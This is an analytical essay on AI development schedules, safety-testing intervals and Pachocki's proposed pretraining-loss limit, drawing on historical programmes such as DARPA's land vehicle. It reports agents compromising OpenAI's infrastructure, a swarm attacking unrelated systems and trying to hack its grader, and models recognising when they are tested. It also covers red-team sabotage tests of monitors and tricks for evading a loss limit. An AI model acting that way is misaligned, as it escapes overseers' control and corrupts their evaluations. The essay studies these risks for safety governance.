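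The last two versions of the goal are similar, so OpenAI did not invent an easier one at the deadline. But the October version could be read as requiring faster research, while the September version requires only that the system can do certain tasks. No version specifies a success rate, so a system that completes one in twenty few-day tasks satisfies the wording as well as one that completes nineteen.

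In spring 2026, an interviewer asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached the milestone. He distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions must be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He didn't give a threshold for either or name a test.

The figure that drew most attention in September was OpenAI's report that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls it three days of research output. A researcher who leaves four agents running for 6.2 hours uses 24.8 agent-hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, even if the agents produce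 nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI's data on tasks are more relevant to the definition. Success rates on tasks that researchers had given to agents, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose from January to July. But a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents wrote. An intern may need direction, so this doesn't contradict the claim. Task length is the larger gap, since eight hours is one working day and the definition mentions tasks of a few days.

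The claim is still plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models would have reached about 46 hours, or nearly six working days, by September. But this extrapolation is for tasks a program can score, and research tasks are often harder to check.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and announced the result. OpenAI did publish figures that weaken its own case, and it warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of activity. But outsiders have nothing to test OpenAI's claim against, so they could not have ruled that it had failed to meet the goal.

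OpenAI could have fixed this in October 2025 with a short document. For example, it could have committed to having outside researchers pick 50 tasks from its backlog in August 2026, each estimated to take two to four days of skilled work. The system would have met the goal by finishing at least 25 to the researchers' satisfaction, with no more than one intervention per task, and finishing only 20 would have been a public failure.

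The automated researcher due in March 2028 has the same problem. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to build a true automated researcher by then "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean a system that handles entire research projects autonomously. OpenAI's September post describes one that "can work under human supervision". A system could fit both descriptions, but a developer that had achieved only supervised work could cite the second to claim it had met the goal.

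### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

OpenAI published no intermediate stages for its deadline. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried a much more detailed schedule in its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion on computing and AI between 1983 and 1993. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would pay only for specific applications with target dates and milestones, but Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, thought research was too uncertain to promise them.

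One application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled scout meant to drive itself across a battlefield. Clinton Kelly, who helped define it, asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too conservative and added about 20 percent. They objected, and the two sides compromised on a schedule that was still more ambitious than the researchers' forecasts.

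National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives both the plan and the results:

| Year | Planned in 1983 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Up to 10 km/h on roads | 1 km of road at an average of 3 km/h |
| 1986 | Avoid fixed obstacles on roads | 4 km of road at 10 km/h |
| 1987 | Up to 5 km/h off-road | Up to 20 km/h on roads, avoiding obstacles, and first off-road drives |
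| 1989 | Up to 10 km/h off-road | Nothing, since DARPA had cancelled the vehicle in April 1988 |
| 1990 | Up to 80 km/h on roads | Nothing, for the same reason |

Good Science Project dates the runs at 10 and 20 km/h about a year earlier. If those dates are right, the vehicle was on schedule until shortly before DARPA gave up on it.

The demonstrations had by then changed the research. In late 1984, DARPA brought the first one forward by six months, to May 1985, so the contractor, Martin Marietta, relied on familiar, off-the-shelf parts. The vehicle completed the course of about 1,000 metres, but its vision system steered only about 85 percent of the way. For the rest, the vehicle followed a path worked out from earlier images, which the distance alone would not show.

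Later demonstrations had press coverage and harder courses. Preparing for one could take six months, and the team ran 400 tests in one two-month period. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. According to the National Research Council, the organisers also chose off-road routes free of obstacles too small for the sensors to detect, so the speeds reached there are little guide to speeds on unknown terrain.

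The vehicle was also supposed to be a test bed for new ideas from universities, but Martin Marietta had little time for that. After the demonstration of November 1987, the vision researcher Takeo Kanade told a review panel that the work was "too much demo-driven". He complained that the company spent much of its effort shopping for existing techniques to assemble for the next show. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), calls part of its chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

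A contractor whose funding depends on a demonstration with such a schedule will reasonably choose existing techniques over new ones. If the demonstration needs five new advances, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being ready in time, the chance that all five will be ready is only about a third.

DARPA had meanwhile paid Carnegie Mellon University to build a separate vehicle, NavLab, without annual demonstrations. Its researchers could try methods that were accurate but far too slow, and wait for faster computers. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, described a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated road images. A later version learned by watching a person drive, and by 1991 the system had reached over 80 km/h. DARPA's forecast of that speed was only about a year too early, but its schedule had not included the method that achieved it.

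This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Carnegie Mellon had unusually good engineers, and a practical way of training such networks had only recently appeared. The applications Cooper promised to Congress had also helped raise DARPA's annual budget for machine vision from $2–3 million to $8–9 million.

In other parts of Strategic Computing, fixed dates did less harm when a demonstration resembled real use. The Navy's planning system ran at Pearl Harbor on the same data as the operational headquarters, and officers tested it there. By 1987 it had cut some planning jobs from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The Air Force's electronic co-pilot succeeded in simulated demonstrations in 1988 and 1989, but it could not do some essential things in realistic conditions, such as recognise certain manoeuvres, and it never reached a standard cockpit. Gwern, in *ARPA and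 SCI*, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature, which no choice of demonstration could have changed.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

DARPA's programme was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982. The ministry planned three years for basic tools, four for larger subsystems and three for a complete prototype. The finished computer was supposed to perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second and support programs that could translate and converse.

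The planners decided at the start to use logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions, and to build special computers to run it quickly. The project showed its results at international conferences in 1984, 1988 and 1992. Its engineers built parallel computers with hundreds of processors, about a year later than planned.

The applications did not follow, and *The New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers needed specialized ones. The ministry offered the project's software to anyone for free.

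Engineers could plan the hardware in stages because they knew roughly how to build it, but nobody knew how to make a computer converse, so any date for that was a guess. The plan also made it hard to change course, since each stage built on the last and all of them depended on the choice made in 1982. A project without stages might have kept to its method just as firmly, though, so the schedule is only partly to blame.

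### How much changes between tests

A testing interval avoids these problems because it doesn't require any capability to exist by a certain day. But it allows a certain amount of unobserved progress. If time horizons double every D months, then in T months they grow by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/D)

The two doubling times below are METR's for 2019 to 2025 and its latest:

| Months between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
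|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 10 times |

A developer that chose to test every six months when progress was slower accepted 1.8-fold growth in time horizons between tests. To keep to the same growth at the faster pace, it would have to test about every three months. If running the tests and writing them up takes six weeks, a developer on a six-month schedule may be relying on results that are seven and a half months old. At the faster pace, time horizons could have grown 4.2-fold in that time.

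Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon at one test and the developer considers 12 hours dangerous. At the slower pace, the developer's models will pass the 12-hour threshold in about four months, and the next test will show this two months later. At the faster pace, they will pass it in two months, and the developer won't find out for almost four more months.

These are averages across many models. A single developer's progress comes in jumps, and a model that arrives the week after a test can go untested for six months. Testing every week would shorten the gap but leave no time for slow tests, such as a month-long attempt by outsiders to steal a model's parameters. The usual solution is to add other triggers for testing, as several companies' frameworks do.

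### How other triggers can fail

A trigger based on compute is easy to apply, because developers know how many operations they have used. But a developer that tests whenever compute quadruples would miss progress that needs no extra compute, such as the gains from better training data that Patel and Han measured. It may also forget to count the compute used for reinforcement learning or by customers running many agents at once.

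Measured progress is closer to what matters. A developer might run a full test whenever a model gains five points on a capability index. But the measured gain has some error. If that error has a standard deviation of three points, a model that has really gained eight points will appear to have gained less than five about 16 percent of the time. An index can also stay flat while a model learns something that none of the index's benchmarks cover.

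Events include security breaches, new products and unexpected laboratory results. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the software service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August, it tightened security for its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Neither decision was related to the September deadline for the research intern.

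OpenAI could respond quickly because it didn't have to wait for a scheduled review. But the first event was a security failure, so the response came after some of the harm. Somebody also has to notice and report events, and staff may not recognise the first sign of a new capability as important.

Restricting a model can also have a narrower effect than it appears to. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59 percent, while the amount used for other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. A developer that restricts one model should therefore also test the models its researchers use instead.

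All these triggers can fail together. A new training method might give a model a dangerous skill with little extra compute, no change in the index and no incident. A test scheduled every three months would still happen. A fixed schedule is therefore a good backstop, and the other triggers can bring the test forward.

### Testing cut short for a launch

Safety testing can finish on schedule and still be too short. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. According to employees, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, but that this was not the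 best way to do them.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test its forthcoming o3 model, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR also said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

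Much of this evidence comes from anonymous employees and testers. A shorter test also isn't always worse, since a computer can run 10,000 automated attempts in a day. But automation helps less with problems that people find by exploring, or with experiments on how much a model helps novices. If testers need two months to find a capability, a one-week test will almost certainly miss it, and the developer will still report that it completed its tests.

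Training often finishes late, and if the launch date is fixed, testers have less time. A developer can prevent this by scheduling the launch for a set period after testers receive the final version, such as eight weeks. If the model is three weeks late, the launch then moves back three weeks and testers still have eight weeks.

### Why developers still need dates

Developers still have reason to set dates, because large projects depend on many teams, and each needs to know when the others expect to finish. The Air Force's co-pilot ran at a sixth of the required speed in its 1988 demonstration. Its planners weren't alarmed, because they expected faster parallel computers from another part of DARPA's programme by about 1990. Without that date, they could not have judged whether the slow result was a problem.

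Fixed dates also make failure visible. If a developer defines "automated researcher" and promises to build one by March 2028, others can check whether it succeeded. Without a date, the developer can always say it needs more time. The land vehicle's schedule distorted the work, but it also led DARPA to review the project after three years instead of ten.

For safety work, the greater risk is often endless postponement. A team that plans to publish its safeguards "when they are ready" competes for staff and computing power with teams that have launches next month. Anthropic set a deadline for its project on finding jailbreaks and finished three months early. The deadline would have let outsiders see any delay, though one success doesn't prove that it helped the project finish.

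### A fixed review with an open result

A developer can keep these benefits by fixing the date of a review without fixing its outcome. The developer in the earlier example won't start a larger training run until outsiders have spent a month trying and failing to steal its current model's parameters. Suppose it schedules a review for 1 March, but the outsiders start late and have had only two weeks by then. The developer still holds the review that day, but it doesn't start the larger run.

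If the run were scheduled to start on 1 March, the developer would begin with half the evidence. If 1 March is instead the date of a fixed review, the reviewers must decide whether to start, wait or change the plan. The criterion requires them to wait, so they record the reason and set another review for 1 April, making the delay public without lowering the standard.

Whether a scheduled review works depends on what happens when evidence is missing. If the run goes ahead unless somebody objects, the review date works like a launch date. The developer should require positive evidence before starting the run, and give the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The developer also has to limit repeated attempts to pass the review, as with any pass-or-fail test.

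Fixed dates are safer for ending permission to use a model than for granting it. A developer might let its staff use a new model for three months, with access ending then unless a new test supports renewal. If the testers are late, staff lose access, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The review is also harder to forget, because people who want to use the model will ask for the review.

In September, OpenAI wrote that whether and how to proceed with automated research must depend on its ability to preserve human control, and that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. On the same day, according to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. If monitoring isn't good enough by early 2028, OpenAI will have to miss its March 2028 date or weaken its condition. It could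 make missing the date easier by announcing now that March 2028 is the date of a review, and saying what evidence it will require and who will judge it.

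## Limits on development measured by pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced its research intern, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a limit on AI development based on pretraining loss, combined with other measurements. Developers would agree on a level and commit not to pass it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, however long that took. They would then agree on the next limit and the next milestone.

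### Why Pachocki chose loss

Pachocki thinks that surprising capabilities emerge mainly because models get better at predicting text. If he is right, pretraining loss tracks general intelligence whether people or AI systems found the improvements. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also argues that loss has stayed informative while benchmarks have become outdated within months of release.

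Loss is also practical to use because a developer can measure it throughout a pretraining run without an answer key or elicitation, and can use a scaling law to predict the final loss before the run starts. The developer could therefore plan a run that stops short of the limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a critic of the proposal, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

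OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has used internal code that it keeps out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, *GPT 4.5*, record their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single store for all of a company's code. Some of the published values are:

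| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Models that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki's forecast of further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.68 gives a typical 100-token passage about 3,000 times (e⁸) the probability that a model with a loss of 0.76 does.

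Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when pretraining loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, because new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once it had fallen below 0.8. He says he doesn't know which abilities to expect, and that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well in that range, because models will more often recognise when they are being tested or trained. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such a model, and how to probe its safety case (the written argument that it is safe to use), before anyone uses it.

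One past association between loss and new abilities is weak evidence for a specific range, and scaling laws give no particular reason to choose 0.70. But the range doesn't have to be exactly right to serve as a limit, because a developer that doesn't know at what loss the next dangerous capability will appear has reason to stop a little beyond what it already understands.

### The break in early 2026

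Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increased about sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. At the later rate, a developer whose best model has a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's range in five to six months, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 years at the earlier rate.

The factor of seven depends on how one fits the lines. Other reasonable fits give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier rate also averages over two very different periods. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved until GPT-5.2.

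Measurement error could explain part of the break. OpenAI measures loss on code, and its recent models may have trained on more code than earlier ones, which would have made loss on code fall faster than loss on other text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites choosing how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining.

Evidence from open models counts against this explanation. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) ranked models by their loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text. The three rankings agreed closely, so a model that predicted code well generally predicted the other text well too. OpenAI's models could still be an exception.

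In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. The company could then apply two years of improvements together and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which left time for another, larger training run, since the largest runs take three or four months. gw regards this as the explanation that others must improve on, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

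If gw is right, the fast decline will end when OpenAI has used up its backlog, and extrapolating 0.156 a year would predict the next capabilities too early. If AI systems are now producing the improvements, the decline could continue or steepen. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish these explanations. Models on the old curve of loss against compute would suggest larger runs, while models well below it would suggest better methods, though those could come from either people or AI.

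Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, provides a partial check. In an update that Techkoll describes, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits gw's account of why OpenAI's break is so sharp. But a catch-up at OpenAI can't explain an acceleration at Anthropic, which must have another cause if it is real.

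### Why other measures show no such break

Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own index show no break at the time corresponding to the sevenfold acceleration in loss, although such an acceleration should affect what models can do. (METR's estimate that Anthropic doubled its pace concerns one company and a period starting in October 2025.) In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that the indexes show no break because models differ in how effectively they use many tokens to reach an answer, as well as in how well they predict the next token. A model can learn to plan, check its work and correct mistakes with almost no change in the pretrained model's loss. Both indexes let models write at length, so this skill raises their scores.

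Suppose, as an invented example, that better prediction added 3 index points a year before 2026 and better use of output added 12, and that the two amounts then swapped. The index would rise by 15 points a year throughout, hiding the break in 2026, when the contribution from prediction quadrupled.

The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI's reasoning models made most of their gains while the company's pretraining loss was flat. But it requires something of a coincidence, because one source of progress has to slow just as the other speeds up. The note doesn't necessarily represent METR's view, and METR describes it as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

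### Loss per token and loss per character

Pretraining losses from different companies can't be compared directly, even if each is measured perfectly, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Once a model has seen the first piece of a long word, it can often guess the rest, which brings down the average. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

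The remedy is to add up the loss over a whole text and divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters. Suppose that two companies test their models on the same 1,000 characters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Total loss (tokens × loss per token) | 190 | 208 |
| Loss per character | 0.190 | 0.208 |
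| Smallest compressed size | 274 bits | 300 bits |

B has the lower loss per token but predicts the text less well. If the limit were 0.70 per token, B would have to stop while A, with the better model, could continue. The last row divides the total loss by ln 2, or 0.693, to convert it to bits. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that, by a theorem of Claude Shannon's, the best possible code for a text uses on average −log₂ of its probability in bits. *the weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized* uses a similar conversion, which divides one model's total loss by the other model's token count. For B that gives 208/250, or 0.83 for each of A's tokens.

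OpenAI staff, including Yo Shavit and Boaz Barak, responded to the objection by saying that the adjustment isn't hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Both replies are fair, but the problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Real progress between the two models would then look like no progress, and the later acceleration would look sharper than it was.

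Converting loss per token to loss per character doesn't make two companies' losses comparable if they use different texts. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than code full of unusual ideas. Kaplan concludes that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. But a company with more tokens per character will show a shallower slope per token for the same improvement. It is safer to compare the ratio of each company's slopes before and after a break, because the number of tokens per character cancels out unless the company has changed its tokenizer.

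Measuring loss on the same text for every developer would be better, but a developer could train on any text it had seen. Ivanov avoided this by using only text that appeared after every model's training data ended. Frontier developers could do the same if an outside body chose new text for each round and had older models retested on it, so that results could be compared across rounds.

### Kaplan's objections

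On 30 November, *Don't Worry About the Vase* called on Anthropic to publish its losses and explain any objections to the measure. Kaplan did both four days later. He gives three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and limiting it could push them towards a more dangerous way of making progress.

For the first objection, he compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates:

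| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. If developers had agreed not to train models to a loss below 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

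Lower loss doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 51 percent. Its loss is 0.67, and the right token is always its first choice. Another model gives the right token a probability of 95 percent four times out of five and 20 percent the fifth time, when it gives a wrong token a higher probability. Its loss is 0.36, but its first choice is wrong a fifth of the time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds by mathematical analysis that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. This matters more when loss is used to set a limit that developers have a reason to evade than when it is used to compare models in one company's series.

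A limit on pretraining loss could be easy to evade. A developer could train its model to put 10 percent of its probability on a meaningless extra token at every step. This raises the loss by 0.105, for example from 0.68 to 0.785, because every correct token now gets nine-tenths of its former probability. When the developer uses the model, it blocks the extra token and gets the original predictions back. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. An inspector would catch tricks this crude. Changes to the training data mixture or the evaluation format would be harder to identify as evasion because developers also make them for good reasons.

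Kaplan's third objection is the most serious, because it applies even to developers that keep to the limit honestly. If they can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and he warns in his post that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, which it can sometimes get by cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The incident shows what could go wrong, but it doesn't show that models with more reinforcement learning and less pretraining would behave worse.

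### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from two things, the loss of its pretrained version and its release date:

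index = a − b·loss + c·date

The constant c measures how much the index rises each year among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. If a limit stopped loss from falling, about 52 percent of that pace would therefore remain (interval 35 to 75 percent), and a year's progress at the current pace would take nearly two years.

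A limit on pretraining loss would probably slow progress by less than half, because the models in the sample come from companies that were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, those companies would move staff and computing power to reinforcement learning. Ivanov therefore describes halving the pace as the most a limit could achieve, and he doubts that the result applies to the leading closed models. But he points out that halving the pace would be better than doing nothing and might be the right amount.

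### Kaplan's alternative measures

Kaplan wants to use pretraining loss alongside measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each covers something that loss leaves out. A capability index includes the gains from reinforcement learning, and the ability to evade monitoring directly affects whether developers can keep control.

These measures are harder to determine accurately than loss. A capability index has errors equivalent to months of progress, METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration range from 1.3 to 3, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test. Developers would also have to agree how to combine the measures. If passing any one of three limits requires a stop, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 27 percent chance of stopping needlessly. If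 a stop requires passing all three, a developer can avoid it by manipulating one measure. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" also leaves open how the measurements would be combined.

To track the pace of development, Anthropic had already suggested in September 2026 that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents' actions, and how they allocate computing power. It published its own figures for all three and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated to slow down. These figures describe the development process, so they can't show whether a particular model is dangerous. But they could help enforce a limit on loss. If developers reported computing power separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning, outsiders could see whether they were shifting work to reinforcement learning, the riskier method.

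### Limiting compute or deployment instead

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers capping computing power instead of models' capabilities or, failing that, requiring delays in deployment. He argues that if a limit applied only to the models a company trains, the company could keep discovering better methods. It could then make a large jump in capabilities as soon as the limit was lifted, and a foreign rival that stole the methods could make that jump immediately. A cap on computing power would also slow research, because researchers need computing power for experiments.

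A company under a fixed compute cap could keep lowering its loss as its methods improved, and a limit on loss is meant to correct that weakness. Tenobrus, a METR staff member quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Patel and Han measured gains equivalent to 44 times the compute over six years. Such gains would come more slowly under a compute cap but would not stop. A limit on loss would count them, but only those made in pretraining.

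Delaying deployment gives outsiders time to test a model and prepare for it, but it doesn't reduce dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model's parameters.

Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient". He would first halt all training until developers had agreed on rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about whether rivals would stop and partly about how dangerous the next models will be, and measuring loss would not resolve either question.

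Limits on pretraining loss, limits on compute and deployment delays restrict different things, so developers could combine them. A limit on pretraining loss would work best as one of several triggers, together with a cap on the compute used for reinforcement learning, because the loss limit wouldn't cover that stage of training.

### What developers have agreed

Developers have so far agreed to work on standards but have not agreed on a limit. Altman says companies agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish standards and best practices for safety, and that talks about loss could help. Amodei writes that the accord also encourages companies to embed independent evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. He also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

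In an interview published by *MIT Technology Review* on 7 December, Pachocki still argued that "we must establish a stopping point". Kaplan has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. A binding limit would be harder to arrange. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

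Companies can also pause development on their own. Altman and Brockman wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside body to verify such measures. A shared limit would need such a body, because otherwise each company would have to trust its rivals' measurements of loss on code that nobody else can see.

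### What a monitoring milestone would have to specify

The other half of Pachocki's proposal, the condition for resuming development, has received less attention. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, but a developer could meet that condition with a new monitor that works no better than the old one. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a limit would become either a permanent ban or a rule that developers abandon under pressure.

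A usable milestone would state which behaviour the monitor must catch, how often it must catch it, and how many false alarms it may raise. Suppose an outside team has agents attempt sabotage 300 times during ordinary work, without telling the staff who run the monitor. If the monitor catches every attempt and the attempts are independent, its true miss rate is probably below 1 percent. Whether that is good enough depends on how often agents try. At a miss rate of 1 percent, an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past the monitor. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one task in 1,000, a company whose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day would get 100 false alarms a day, and the milestone should require enough staff to examine them.

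The sabotage attempts also have to resemble what a model would do without instructions. An agent told to commit sabotage may not try to hide it in its reasoning, so the outside team should use some agents trained to conceal their plans. The team should also keep some of its methods secret from the developer.

The hardest requirement is that the monitor must work on models beyond the limit, which nobody may build until the milestone is met. Testers can only try the monitor on weaker models and look for a trend. If it catches 99 percent of attempts by a model with a loss of 0.90, 97 percent at 0.82 and 90 percent at 0.76, it will probably do worse at 0.70. If it catches 99 percent at all three, that is encouraging, but a model that suddenly learns to hide its reasoning could still defeat the monitor.

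A milestone could allow for this by permitting only a short step past the limit. For example, developers could lower the loss by 0.02, and the outside team would then test the monitor on the new model before anyone went further. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would need a new test about every seven weeks.
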